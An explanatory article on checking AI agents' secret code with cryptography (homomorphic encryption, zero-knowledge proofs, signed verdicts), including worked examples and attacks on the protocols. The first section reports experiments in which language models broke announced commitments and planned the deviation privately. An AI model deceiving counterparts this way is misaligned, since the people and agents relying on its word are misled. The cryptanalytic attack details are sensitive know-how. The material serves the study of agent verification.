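# Cryptographic verification of AI agents' code and trustworthiness without trusted hardware

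## What the parties need to check and the cryptographic tools they use

Cryptographic verification of an agent's code lets the owner of a program show someone else that the program has a certain property while keeping the program secret. Agents here are programs that act for a person or a firm, for example by negotiating a contract or paying a supplier, and they increasingly deal with other agents. A is the party that owns the hidden program and wants others to trust it, and B is the party that wants to check it. B uses a validator, a program that takes source code (or the weights of a neural network) as input and outputs a verdict of pass or fail.

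### Cooperation between programs that can read each other

The Prisoner's Dilemma, a standard model in game theory, shows what B stands to gain from knowing A's code. Two players choose once, at the same time, whether to cooperate or defect. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, use the traditional payoffs, given here with A's payoff first:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
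|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A gets more by defecting whatever B does (5 rather than 3 if B cooperates, 1 rather than 0 if B defects). The same holds for B, so two players who each look after their own payoff get 1 each, when both could have had 3. Only the order of the four payoffs matters. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) gives the example of two programmers who each decide whether to open some private disk space to public use. Both gain if both open it, but each does best by using the other's space and keeping their own closed.

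A promise to cooperate does not change the payoffs in the table, so a self-interested player has the same reason to defect after making it. Experiments with large language models are consistent with this. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had six models play four games of this type, and all six always defected when they played a game once with no further arrangement. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) added a public announcement before the private choice, and nine models departed from the announced action in about 56.6% of scenarios. The researchers had written those announcements, which may have made them easier to ignore. In a companion experiment, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) let three models make their own announcements over ten rounds. The models broke between 0% and 98.6% of them, depending on the model and the game. Where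 the rate was highest, the models' private plans already included the deviation more than 90% of the time. Some deviations did no harm (one group of models announced that they would order the expensive meal on a shared bill and then ordered the cheap one), but a listener still could not have relied on the announcement.

In Tennenholtz's version of the game, each player submits a program instead of choosing a move directly. Each program can read the other's text as a file, and a computer runs them both. Consider the program "if the other program is identical to this one, cooperate; otherwise defect". If both players submit it, both programs cooperate and each player gets 3. If one player submits anything else, the other player's program defects and the deviator gets at most 1. The pair is therefore a program equilibrium, meaning that no player can do better by replacing only their own program.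 Tennenholtz also proved that in any finite game, programs of this kind can sustain every achievable set of payoffs that gives each player at least the lowest payoff the others could force on that player.

This result makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it, since two programs that always defect are still an equilibrium. It is also fragile, because an extra space in one copy makes the texts differ, and both programs then defect. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposed avoiding this by having the programs simulate each other. Programs can also avoid it by searching for proofs about each other's behaviour.

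Language models can already do some of the code reading. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner gave models the Python code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. When the class names were masked, the best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time. When every name in the code was replaced with a meaningless string, its accuracy fell only to 84.2%. The task was narrow and the models date from 2025 or earlier, but the small drop suggests that scrambling the names in a program does little to hide its strategy from a capable reader.

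### Why an agent would hide its code

An opponent can read code as easily as a partner can. Suppose A refuses to pay when someone threatens it, because a record of paying attracts more threats. Its one exception is that it pays if the threatened damage exceeds £1 million. A does best if it is known for never paying and keeps this exception secret, because few people will then threaten it and it can still pay to avoid a disaster. An opponent who finds the number in the source code knows exactly how large a threat will make A pay. This policy doesn't affect whether A would keep its side of an ordinary trade with B, which may be all B wants to know.

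*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) describes a similar case in which two countries are on the verge of war over territory. The second country may have a strong army. If it could prove this, the first would offer it a larger share of the territory and they would avoid war. But inspectors who measured the army's strength would also learn which of two locations was its weak point. Without an inspection, the first country would not risk a sneak attack, because it would lose more from a wrong guess than it would gain from a right one. Once it knew the location, it would attack. The second country therefore refuses the inspectors, and war follows if the first thought a strong army unlikely enough. Full disclosure is possible in this model but does not help, because it reveals the weak point along with the army's strength.

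Commercial secrecy is a more ordinary reason. *Secure and trusted white-box verification* (Cai, Karakostas and Wassyng, 2018) describes a car manufacturer that buys an engine component from a subcontractor and has to confirm that it meets the specification. The subcontractor will not reveal the design because its settings took years to tune. The manufacturer can still feed the component inputs and look at the outputs, which is called black-box testing.

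Test results are weak evidence about an agent that could gain by deceiving its tester. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) point out in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that if B sees only how a program behaves on a set of test inputs, A can change its behaviour on every other input without B noticing. Testing deters A only if A's program cannot tell a test from a real transaction. Checking the code itself can in principle cover inputs that B never tried, which is why it is worth looking for a way to check code without reading it.

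### What a pass has to establish

When B receives a pass, B is relying on three claims, any one of which can be false while the other two are true.

The code must have the property that the validator tests for. For example, the property might be that the program never sends money to an account outside a fixed list, or that it cooperates in the game above whenever it can establish that its counterpart will cooperate too. B has to choose a property that B cares about and that a validator can decide from the code, and these two requirements often conflict.

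B also needs evidence, called binding to the running program, that A runs the code B checked. Otherwise, A could submit a harmless program for the check and run a different one. A cannot do this in Tennenholtz's setting, because the computer that lets the programs compare their texts also runs them, but two agents on separate machines share no such computer. In the Prisoner's Dilemma without binding, if B cooperates whenever the check passes, A submits cooperative code, runs a program that defects, and gets 5 while B gets 0. B can foresee this and will ignore the result, so both players defect and get 1 each.

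Duclaux and colleagues prove a general form of this argument. They say a player has undetectable deviations if, for any program the player might submit, there is a substitute that looks the same to the opponent and takes whatever action the player prefers. When both players have undetectable deviations, the outcomes that programs can sustain in equilibrium (without randomising) are exactly those of the original game, so program equilibrium adds no new ones. The theorem concerns idealised players with a finite list of programs, but the lesson carries over well. A proof about a file on A's disk has no strategic value to B unless something ties that file to A's actions.

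Lastly, the verdict must reach B unaltered. This is a simple matter of message delivery when the code is public, but it is harder when B runs the validator on an encrypted copy of the code. The verdict is then encrypted too, and only A has the key, so B has to rely on A to decrypt it, and A could report "pass" whatever the result. In one remedy, the signed-verdict protocol, the validator adds B's signature to the verdict before A decrypts it.

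### The cryptographic tools

Encryption turns a message into a ciphertext, which looks like noise to anyone without the key. To encrypt the four bits 1011 with the secret key 0110, the sender flips each message bit where the key has a 1, which gives 1101. Flipping the same bits again recovers the message. If the sender never reuses the key, a reader without it learns nothing, since 1101 could have come from any four-bit message. Modern schemes allow a short key to protect many messages. Public-key schemes use two keys, so that anyone can encrypt with the public key but only the holder of the secret key can decrypt. Public-key encryption has to mix fresh randomness into each ciphertext. Otherwise, anyone could find out whether an encrypted verdict was a pass or a fail by encrypting both words with the public key and comparing the results with the ciphertext.

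A digital signature is a value that only the holder of a secret signing key can produce for a given message and that anyone can check with the matching public key. If B signs the message "pass", A can store it and show it later, and B will recognise it as genuine. If A has a signed "fail" and changes the word to "pass", the signature no longer matches the message. Signing does not hide the message.

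A commitment is a short value that binds its owner to a piece of data without revealing the data. Suppose A wants to bid £40 in an auction but keep the bid secret until bidding closes. A joins the number 40 to a long random number, runs the result through a hash function (a public function that is easy to compute and infeasible to reverse), and publishes the output. When bidding closes, A reveals both numbers and everyone recomputes the hash to check that it matches. Without the random number, a rival could find the bid by hashing every number from 1 to 100 and seeing which output matched. A can commit to a whole program in the same way, and the published value is just as short.

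Fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) lets someone without the decryption key compute on encrypted data and get an encrypted result. If A sends encryptions of 3 and 5, B can produce an encryption of 8 without learning any of the three numbers. Cai and colleagues use a definition in which an evaluation algorithm takes the public key, some ciphertexts and a circuit, which is a function written as a fixed network of elementary operations on bits. The algorithm's output decrypts to what the circuit would have given on the plain data. Addition and multiplication of single bits are enough to build any circuit. A program with loops must first be converted into a circuit, with each loop written out up to some maximum number of rounds.

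The definition also limits the length of the output. Without that limit, a scheme could simply attach the circuit to the ciphertexts and leave the work to whoever decrypts. The definition does not require the result to hide which circuit B computed. That is a further property, called circuit privacy, which means that the key holder learns the output and nothing else about the function. Plain FHE also gives A no evidence about which function B evaluated.

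A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true and reveals nothing beyond its truth. Suppose B is colour-blind and holds two balls, one red and one green, which look identical to B. A wants to prove that they differ. B hides the balls behind their back, either swaps them or leaves them as they were, and shows them again. A then says whether B swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, A could only guess, and the chance of guessing right 20 times in a row would be 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, B is convinced that the balls differ but still does not know which one is red. NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes a further form, the proof of knowledge, in which the prover shows that they know a secret (called a witness, which for A is the source code) that fits a public statement.

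Secure two-party computation lets two parties compute a function of their private inputs and learn only the agreed outputs. In Andrew Yao's example, two millionaires find out which of them is richer without telling each other what they own. In one of Yao's methods, the garbled circuit, one party writes the function as a circuit and replaces the 0 and the 1 on every wire with two random-looking labels. The other party receives one label for each input wire and works through the circuit gate by gate to the output, without knowing which bits the labels stand for. A sub-protocol delivers the labels for this second party's own inputs without revealing those inputs to the first party. As Cai and colleagues note, a garbled circuit of the original type is secure for only one use. The output itself can also reveal something about a private input. For example, a millionaire with £5 million who learns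 that the other is richer knows that the other has more than £5 million.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor meant to run code that the machine's owner can neither read nor alter. A could load its program into one, B could load the validator, and the chip would output only the verdict and a signed statement of which code it is running. B then has to trust the chip's maker and the chip's resistance to tampering, whereas the other tools rely on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. *Scaling Trust* (2026), a programme thesis from the British research funding agency ARIA, describes secure hardware as already practical but with weaker guarantees, and the cryptographic tools as not yet practical for many applications.

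Encryption and signatures are mature and have official standards. FHE and zero-knowledge proofs are at an earlier stage, and NIST lists both among the tools it has not itself specified. In January 2026, *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) invited the public to submit cryptographic schemes for study, including FHE and zero-knowledge proofs. NIST is holding preview talks on planned submissions until 13 October 2026.

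### Two kinds of untrustworthy party

Whether a protocol is secure depends on what the parties might do. An honest-but-curious party follows the protocol but tries to learn more than it should from everything it receives. A malicious party may also depart from the protocol in any way. For example, an honest-but-curious B runs the agreed validator and then studies the ciphertexts, whereas a malicious B might replace the validator with a program that tests whether A's payment threshold is above £500,000. A malicious A might encrypt someone else's well-behaved program in place of its own.

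Protecting against malicious parties adds overhead. Cai and colleagues give one protocol for a developer who always answers the verifier's queries correctly, and a second, which adds commitments, for a developer who may not. Agents with opposed interests should plan for the malicious case, because A would not need a cryptographic proof if B could count on A to follow instructions.

### Which tool fits which case

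The choice of tool depends on what each side is willing to show.

| A's code | B's validator | How B obtains the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Public | B runs the validator on the code |
| Public | Hidden | B does the same in private |
| Hidden | Public | A proves in zero knowledge that the code passes |
| Hidden | Hidden | A and B use FHE or secure two-party computation |

When the code is hidden and the validator is public, A can run the validator itself and only needs to convince B of the verdict. A publishes a commitment *h* to its code *c*, made with a random number *r*, and proves in zero knowledge that it knows some *c* and *r* such that *h* is the commitment to *c* under *r* and the validator outputs pass on *c*. B checks the proof directly, so A cannot misreport the verdict. A also knows exactly which question it is answering and can refuse if the question concerns its threshold.

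B may still have reasons to keep the validator hidden. If A can study the test, A can write a program that passes it and misbehaves in some way the test overlooks, and the validator may also contain B's own secrets. Neither party can then compute the verdict alone, because A doesn't have the validator and B doesn't have the code. With FHE, B evaluates the validator on A's encrypted code, and the scheme needs circuit privacy so that the result doesn't reveal the validator to A. With two-party computation, the code and the validator are the two private inputs. Both methods require A to accept a test it cannot see, which is a lot to ask if A hid its code to protect a number.

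None of the four arrangements binds the code to A's behaviour. Even when A publishes its full source code, B needs separate evidence that A is running it.

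## Checking encrypted source code and returning a signed verdict

When A hides its code and B hides its validator, B can run the validator on an encrypted copy of the code, but only A can decrypt the verdict. *Zero-Knowledge Cooperation*, a post by bryjnar on the rationality forum LessWrong, describes a three-message protocol that returns the verdict to B without letting A change it. The post probably dates from late 2017, because bryjnar describes functional decision theory as new, and GreaterWrong (2017), a mirror of LessWrong, lists a link to the paper on that theory under 20 October 2017.

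Under functional decision theory, an agent chooses as though it were settling the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure runs. It has to reason about how another party's actions relate to its own algorithm, and that party can help most directly by handing over its source code. bryjnar objects that source code reveals too much, including the threshold at which an agent pays a threatener and, less obviously, how much computing the agent does before it acts. A real agent can only approximate an ideal decision theory, perhaps by using a fixed number of cycles on each choice. An adversary who knew that number could build a situation just complicated enough to make the agent choose badly. Since nobody can list every such detail in advance, bryjnar recommends hiding as much as possible and conveying only that the agent is likely to cooperate.

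### The three messages

A starts with a key for fully homomorphic encryption (FHE), and B starts with a signing key. B also extends the validator so that its final step signs the verdict with B's key. The parties then proceed as follows.

1. A encrypts its source code with its own key and sends the ciphertexts to B.
2. B runs the extended validator on the ciphertexts. This produces an encryption of the verdict together with B's signature on the verdict, and B sends it to A.
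3. A decrypts the result and checks that it has the agreed form, which is a single pass or fail with a signature. If so, A sends the verdict and signature back unencrypted, and B checks the signature.

If *c* is the code, *V* the validator and *v* = *V*(*c*) the verdict, the messages are:

| Sender | Message |
|---|---|
| A | Enc_A(*c*) |
| B | Enc_A(*v*, Sign_B(*v*)) |
| A | *v*, Sign_B(*v*) |

A's check on the form protects the code. Without this check, B could write a "validator" that copies its input to its output, and A would decrypt its own source code and send it to B. The check limits B to one bit of information, but bryjnar acknowledges that this could be any single bit about A's code, and A cannot tell which.

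### Why B signs inside the encrypted computation

B can't prevent A from misreporting the verdict by signing the encrypted verdict before sending it, because the signature only confirms which ciphertext B sent. To check that this ciphertext decrypts to the verdict A reports, B would need A's decryption key or a further proof that A decrypted it correctly. Signing the verdict after A reports it doesn't help either, because B would be signing whatever A chose to report.

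The signature must therefore cover the plain verdict but be made before either party can read it. FHE allows this because signing is a computation on bits, so B can write the signing algorithm as a circuit and attach it to the end of the validator. The circuit, which has B's signing key built in, takes the encrypted verdict and outputs an encrypted signature that B cannot read. When A decrypts the result, A gets a signed "pass" or "fail" and cannot turn a signed "fail" into a signed "pass".

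The signed message has to identify the particular run, or A could reuse a pass from an earlier run. The encryption scheme also needs circuit privacy, because B's signing key is now part of the function that B computes and A might otherwise recover the key.

### A worked example with whole numbers

Van Dijk, Gentry and colleagues (2010), in *Fully Homomorphic Encryption over the Integers*, describe a scheme simple enough to work by hand. The secret key is an odd number *p*. To encrypt a bit *m*, A picks a large random number *q* and a small random number *r*, and computes

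Enc(*m*) = *m* + 2*r* + *pq*.

To decrypt, A divides the ciphertext by *p*. The bit was 1 if the remainder is odd and 0 if it is even. This works because the division removes *pq* and leaves *m* + 2*r*, and adding the even number 2*r* doesn't change whether *m* is odd or even. The remainder *m* + 2*r* is the noise, and it has to stay well below *p*.

Suppose that A's whole program is two bits long, that both bits are 1, and that the key is *p* = 1001. A encrypts the bits like this:

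| Bit | *r* | *q* | Ciphertext |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 57 | 1 + 6 + 57,057 = 57,064 |
| 1 | 2 | 41 | 1 + 4 + 41,041 = 41,046 |

B's validator checks whether both bits are 1 by multiplying them. B multiplies the ciphertexts without knowing *p* and gets 57,064 × 41,046 = 2,342,248,944. A divides this by 1001 and gets a remainder of 35, which is odd, so the verdict is pass.

The remainder is 35 because the two ciphertexts are 7 and 5 more than multiples of 1001. When B multiplies them, every term except 7 × 5 is a multiple of 1001 and adds nothing to the remainder. A product is odd only if both factors are odd, so the result decrypts to 1 only if both bits were 1. If the second bit had been 0, with the same *r* and *q*, its ciphertext would have been 41,045. The product would then have left a remainder of 7 × 4 = 28, which is even, so the verdict would have been fail. B can also add the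 ciphertexts. Their sum, 98,110, leaves a remainder of 12, which decrypts to 0, the correct result for 1 + 1 on single bits with the carry dropped.

A real signature is too long to compute by hand, but B is the only party who has to check this one, so a secret codeword for each verdict can stand in for it. Say B chooses 101 for pass and 110 for fail. If *v* is the verdict bit, the three bits of the right codeword are 1, *v* + 1 and *v* (again dropping any carry). B computes all three from the encrypted verdict:

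| Codeword bit | What B sends | Remainder | A reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| *v* + 1 | 2,342,248,945 | 36 | 0 |
| *v* | 2,342,248,944 | 35 | 1 |

A decrypts 101 and returns it, and B recognises the codeword for pass. If the code had failed, A would have decrypted 110 and would have had to guess the other codeword. With three bits that is easy, but with 128 bits it is hopeless. (In this bare form A could also work out the other codeword from the way the three ciphertexts are related, which is exactly the kind of leak that circuit privacy rules out.)

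The example also shows why FHE was hard to achieve. Suppose B then multiplied the encrypted verdict by itself. The answer should still be 1, but the noise would be 35 × 35 = 1225. This is more than 1001, so the division would leave a remainder of 224, which is even, and A would read a fail. Each multiplication can double the number of digits in the noise, so the scheme can handle only a limited number of multiplications in a row, which is why van Dijk and colleagues call it "somewhat homomorphic".

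Craig Gentry, who co-wrote the paper, had found a way round this limit, called bootstrapping, in 2009. A gives B an encryption of A's own secret key. When a ciphertext becomes too noisy, B uses the encrypted key to run the decryption procedure on it as an encrypted computation. This produces a new ciphertext of the same bit, whose noise depends only on the decryption procedure. B can then continue, as long as the scheme can handle its own decryption procedure plus at least one more operation. The integer scheme could not do this until Van Dijk and colleagues simplified its decryption procedure. A validator that reads a whole program and signs the result needs far more multiplications in a row than this example does.

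Numbers this small are insecure because an eavesdropper who collected a few more of A's ciphertexts could try every odd number up to a few thousand and keep the one that always left a small remainder. The scheme's security depends on making that search infeasible, which requires very large numbers. One setting that van Dijk and colleagues suggest makes *q* about *n*³ bits long when the key has *n* bits. For a key of only 100 bits, *q* would be about a million bits long, and A would need a number of that size for every bit of source code. The schemes in common use today are built differently, mostly from vectors or polynomials with added noise, and are far more compact. bryjnar described the overhead of FHE as prohibitive and offered the protocol as a demonstration that such a check is possible.

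### What each party knows after each message

If both parties follow the protocol and the encryption has circuit privacy, their knowledge develops as follows.

| After | A knows | B knows |
|---|---|---|
| A sends the encrypted code | Its own code and key | Roughly how long the code is |
| B sends the encrypted verdict | The verdict and B's signature on it | Nothing new |
| A sends the signed verdict | That B now has the verdict | The verdict, and that B's own validator produced it |

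B can estimate the code's length by counting ciphertexts. A can hide the length by padding the code to a standard size, and the circuit needs an input of fixed size anyway.

A learns the verdict before B does and could decline to pass it on. B should treat silence as a fail, since an agent whose code passed has good reason to answer. Circuit privacy keeps A from learning what the validator tested. Without it, A might learn a good deal. In the example above, A knows that its two ciphertexts had noise of 7 and 5, so it can infer from a remainder of 35 that B multiplied them.

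At the end, B has learned something about the data that A encrypted in the first message, but not whether A actually runs that code, as bryjnar also notes.

### Whether the protocol is a zero-knowledge proof

bryjnar believes that it is one, for two reasons. B cannot repeat the demonstration for somebody else, because that would take A's secret key. A log of the messages is also no evidence for a third party, because B could have given A the signed verdict beforehand. Only B is surprised when A produces a message with B's signature on it, because only B knows that A could not have had it already.

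Both points are sound, but they concern what an outsider can conclude from the exchange, while zero knowledge is defined by what B learns. A proof is zero-knowledge if B, knowing only that the statement is true, could have produced a convincing imitation of the whole conversation alone. B therefore learns nothing about A's secret from the real conversation beyond the truth of the statement.

An honest B passes this test. B can generate an FHE key, encrypt random text of the right length, run the validator on it, and sign the word "pass" in the ordinary way. Nobody without the keys could tell the result from a real exchange, so an honest B learns only the verdict.

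If B is dishonest, the protocol protects A less than a zero-knowledge proof would. In a zero-knowledge proof, both sides know which statement A is proving. Here the statement is that A's code passes the validator, but only B knows what the validator tests. B could secretly test A's payment threshold instead and learn the result, which may be the one bit A most wanted to hide.

Other features of the protocol that look unlike a proof don't count against bryjnar's claim. Ilango, in *Gödel in Cryptography* (2025), explains that by a result of Goldreich and Oren, zero-knowledge proofs have to give up two properties of ordinary mathematical proofs. An ordinary proof fits in a single message, and no valid proof of a false statement exists. The signed-verdict protocol lacks both properties. It takes three messages, and a valid signature on "pass" exists as a string of bits even when A's code fails,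 although A has no feasible way to find it.

The protocol is better described as secure two-party computation. A's private input is the code, B's private inputs are the validator and the signing key, and the agreed function runs the validator on the code and signs the one-bit result. The protocol does not guarantee that the validator checks for a property A would want to disclose.

bryjnar's remarks about third parties still matter in practice. Suppose an outsider, C, reads the complete log of a successful check. A and B could have made it up together, by having A encrypt anything at all and B sign "pass". B could even have made it up alone with an invented key, unless A signs its own messages. The log therefore gives C no reason to think that A's code passed anything. This protects A, because a B who received a fail cannot prove it to A's other trading partners. It is also a nuisance to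 A, who has to repeat the whole computation for every new partner.

If C trusts B, however, A can use B's verdict as a reference. B signs a message such as "A's code passed my test" with an ordinary digital signature, which anyone can check, and A shows it to C. C then relies on B being honest and having set a sensible test. If B does not want its verdict used as a reference, it can use secret codewords, as in the example above, because they mean nothing to anyone else.

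### Showing a private record of cooperation

bryjnar also suggests that A could show B how it has behaved in the past. An agent has reasons to keep its record private, since the record might show that it once gave in to a threat. bryjnar's solution is to publish the results of past games under tokens instead of names. An entry might say that the player with token 13 cooperated. When A wants to impress B, A proves in zero knowledge that token 13 is its own. B then knows something about A's past that the public does not.

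bryjnar does not specify the proof, but a method that Claus Schnorr published in 1989 would do. Here is a version with small numbers, in which the parties keep only the remainder after dividing by 23. The powers of 2 then repeat every 11 steps, so exponents matter only up to multiples of 11. Before the game, A chose a secret number, 7, and computed its token as 2⁷ = 128, which leaves 13. Later, A and B do the following.

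1. A picks a random number, 4, keeps it secret, and sends B the value 2⁴ = 16.
2. B picks a random challenge from 0 to 10, say 3, and sends it to A.
3. A computes 4 + 3 × 7 = 25, subtracts 22 (two full cycles of 11), and sends B the answer 3.

B then checks that 2³ equals 16 × 13³ modulo 23. The left side is 8. On the right, 13³ leaves a remainder of 12, and 16 × 12 = 192 leaves 8, so B accepts. Someone who did not know the secret number could prepare an answer to one challenge in advance, and would succeed one time in 11. In practice the numbers are hundreds of digits long and the chance is negligible. A's answer does not reveal the secret, because the random 4 masks it.

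B could have written this conversation alone by choosing the challenge 3 and the answer 3 first, then finding the opening value that passes the check, which is 16. A log of the conversation is therefore not evidence to anyone else, just as bryjnar wanted. This depends on B choosing the challenge without looking at A's opening value. If B computes the challenge by hashing that value, nobody can work backwards like this, and the log becomes evidence that B can show to others. A can prevent this by requiring B to commit to the challenge before A sends anything.

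Foresight Institute's *5. IMPROVE COOPERATION* reports a proposal by Balaji Srinivasan that people use the same kind of proof, a zero-knowledge proof, to carry their reputation points to a new username or platform.

Keeping a private record takes far less computation than running a validator under FHE, and the record covers what A did, which a source code check does not. But it has serious gaps as evidence. A chooses which tokens to claim, so an agent that cooperated in ten games and cheated in ninety can show B only the ten. A can also play games against itself to build up a good record, buy the secret number behind someone else's token, or replace its program after earning a good reputation. A registry could close some of these gaps by issuing one permanent token to each agent and recording every game under it. But anyone who learned which token was A's could then read A's whole history,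 including the times it paid.

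## Weaknesses of the signed-verdict protocol and their repairs

The signed-verdict protocol stops A from changing the verdict, but both parties can still cheat. B can run a test A never agreed to, leak extra bits of A's code through the signature, or try to recover A's decryption key. A can learn some of B's secrets from the noise in the encrypted verdict, or present an old passing verdict as a new one. Small changes to the protocol fix most of these problems. Ensuring that B runs the agreed validator is much harder and requires either a proof about the encrypted computation or a different kind of protocol.

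### B chooses which bit to learn

A can check the form of the verdict but not what B's validator tested. Suppose B wants to find A's payment threshold, the smallest threat at which A's code pays, and knows only that it is a whole number of pounds up to £1 million. B writes a "validator" that runs A's code on an invented threat of £500,000 and outputs pass if the code pays. If the code pays, B tries £250,000 next; if not, £750,000. A sees only a correctly signed verdict from each run, but each run halves the range of possible thresholds. Twenty runs are enough to find the threshold, since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576.

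A can cap what B learns by limiting the number of runs, because *k* one-bit answers cannot carry more than *k* bits. After three runs, B would still have about 125,000 possible values to choose from. The limit has to cover all of A's partners together, or B could come back under a new name or pool its answers with other agents. But a limit doesn't control which bit B learns, and the first may be the most valuable. For example, someone planning to use a threat to demand £500,000 from A needs only one run to find out whether A would pay.

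B can also use its bits to learn A's decryption key, which would let B read the whole source code from A's first message. In the whole-number scheme, A's key was 1001, and the codewords were 101 for pass and 110 for fail. Suppose B knows that the key is an odd number between 512 and 1023. B ignores A's code and sends the plain numbers 1, 769 and 768 in place of the encrypted codeword. All three are smaller than 1001, so taking the remainder after dividing by the key leaves them unchanged, and A reads 110, a fail. If the key had been smaller than 768, subtracting that odd key would have made 769 even and 768 odd, and A would have read 101, a pass. B therefore learns from the fail that the key is above 769. B can find the key in about eight such runs.

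Real schemes take more queries to break but have the same weakness. *Verifiable Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (Viand, Knabenhans and Hithnawi, 2023) notes that practical key-recovery attacks exist for all the major FHE schemes. zkFHE, a project on combining FHE with zero-knowledge proofs, warns that all known standard schemes "break catastrophically" under realistic assumptions about attackers.

*Reaction Attack on CKKS Deployments with Asymptotically Optimal Query Complexity* (Bian, Choe and colleagues, 2026) shows that an attacker can recover a client's key in CKKS, an encryption scheme for approximate arithmetic, by learning only whether the client accepts or rejects each result. With keys of 4,096 coefficients, each −1, 0 or 1, recovering the whole key took about 6,800 queries and 30 seconds. With 65,536 coefficients, it took about 109,000 queries and, in one setting, a little under two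 and a half hours. Every trial succeeded. The client cannot easily recognise the queries, because each contains fresh randomness and can be added to an honest result. The attack also uses some public keys that servers often already hold for computing on ciphertexts, but it leaves the underlying encryption unbroken.

Bootstrapping can make B's task even easier, because it gives B an encryption of A's secret key. TFHE, a scheme for computing on single bits, encrypts the key under a second key, as *Cryptanalysis on Lightweight Verifiable Homomorphic Encryption* (2025) describes. B could therefore return an encrypted bit of the key in place of the verdict. Bian and colleagues attribute the earliest such attack on FHE to Zhang, Plantard and Susilo, who used the published encryptions of the key bits in Gentry's scheme and in schemes over the integers.

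A can defeat all of these attacks by making a new key for every run. B then gets at most a few bits about each key and can't usefully combine bits about different keys. However, A has to encrypt its code again for each run and send B a new set of the auxiliary keys that the computation needs. B can also still accumulate bits about the code over many runs, because the code stays the same.

### Comparing ciphertexts

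A commenter on bryjnar's post suggested a way for B to get many bits of information about A from a single run. Once A has returned a pass, B knows that the encrypted verdict it computed was an encryption of 1. B still has A's encrypted code, so it can compute further encrypted answers, such as whether A would pay £500,000 if threatened. If B could compare each answer with the known encryption of 1, it could learn the answers to as many such questions as it liked without any more help from A.

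As bryjnar replied, the randomness in a proper encryption scheme blocks this attack. In the whole-number example, 57,064 and 41,046 both encrypt 1, and so does the verdict 2,342,248,944. When B computes a new answer and gets a different number, it cannot tell whether that number encrypts 0 or 1. Subtracting one ciphertext from the other doesn't help, because the difference is another ciphertext that B cannot read. Any general method for telling whether two ciphertexts encrypt the same bit would break the scheme's basic security.

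### Hidden messages in the signature

Many signature schemes use a fresh random number for each signature, so the same message has a huge number of valid signatures. Gustavus Simmons showed in 1983 that a signer can hide a message in this choice, a method he called a subliminal channel. In the signed-verdict protocol, the circuit that produces the signature also takes A's code as input, so B can build the circuit to use a piece of that code as the "random" number.

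Schnorr's proof, which A used earlier to claim a token, becomes a signature if the signer computes the challenge by hashing the opening value together with the message. B can recover the piece of A's code from such a signature. Suppose B's signing key is 7 and the circuit takes the number 4 from A's code instead of picking one at random. If the challenge is 3, the answer is 4 + 3 × 7 = 25, which is 3 modulo 11. The signature is valid, so A returns it. B knows the key and the challenge, so B can subtract 3 × 7 = 21 from 3 to get −18, which is 4 modulo 11. In a signature of ordinary size, the hidden number has about 256 bits. A threshold of up to £1 million fits into 20 bits, so B could read it in one run instead of twenty. B can also have the circuit scramble the hidden bits with a secret key so that A cannot tell the signature from an honest one.

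The parties can close this channel with a scheme in which each message has only one valid signature, such as Boneh–Lynn–Shacham (BLS) signatures. A checks the signature with B's public key before returning it, which leaves one possible reply for a pass and one for a fail. Schemes in which the signer derives the random number from the message by a fixed rule don't solve the problem, because A cannot check that B followed the rule.

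A simpler repair does without signing under encryption. It builds on the secret codewords of the earlier example.

1. B picks two long random tokens for this run, one for pass and one for fail, and sends A the hash of each.
2. B runs the validator on the encrypted code, and the last step of the circuit selects the token that matches the verdict.
3. A decrypts the token and checks that its hash is one of the two that B sent. If it is, A returns the token.

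B cannot hide anything in the token, because a third token with a matching hash would be a collision, and nobody knows how to find collisions in a good hash function. A cannot work out the pass token from its hash. Selecting a token also takes much less computation than signing, because once B has the encrypted verdict, selection needs only additions, whereas a signature needs a large circuit of its own. To let other agents rely on the verdict, B can sign the two hashes and their meanings in the ordinary way, outside the encrypted computation.

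### Refusing to answer

Even with tokens, A can still respond in three ways, by returning the pass token, returning the fail token, or refusing because the result has the wrong form. B can exploit the refusal by building a circuit that deliberately outputs nonsense in some cases, for example when the threshold is in the top third of the range. Each run then divides the range by three instead of two. Thirteen runs are enough to find one value among a million, since 3¹³ is 1,594,323.

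A can prevent this by staying silent unless it has the pass token. B then cannot distinguish a fail from a malformed result, and each run reveals at most one bit. B loses little, because it should treat silence as a fail anyway, though it can no longer tell a fail from a lost message. If A wants to return fail verdicts, it can instead stop dealing with B after the first malformed result. Then *k* runs have fewer than 2^(*k*+1) possible sequences of answers, so the refusal reveals less than one extra bit in total. Neither rule protects a key that A reuses, because the attack by Bian and colleagues needs only one bit per run.

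### What A can learn from the noise

A has the decryption key, so it sees the whole remainder of each ciphertext, not just whether the remainder is odd or even. This can be enough to forge a pass. Suppose A's code fails in the whole-number example because its second bit is 0. The encrypted verdict is then 57,064 × 41,045 = 2,342,191,880, which leaves a remainder of 28. B has chosen the tokens 10110 for pass and 11010 for fail. Where the two tokens have the same bit, B sends that bit. Where they differ, B sends the encrypted verdict, plus 1 if the fail token has a 1 in that position.

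| Pass token | Fail token | What B sends | Remainder | A reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 2,342,191,881 | 29 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 2,342,191,880 | 28 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A reads 11010, the fail token. The remainders of 29 and 28 show that the second and third bits depend on the verdict, so the pass and fail tokens must differ in exactly those bits. A flips both, gets 10110, and confirms that its hash matches the one B sent for pass. B then accepts code that failed. The same trick works on a 128-bit token.

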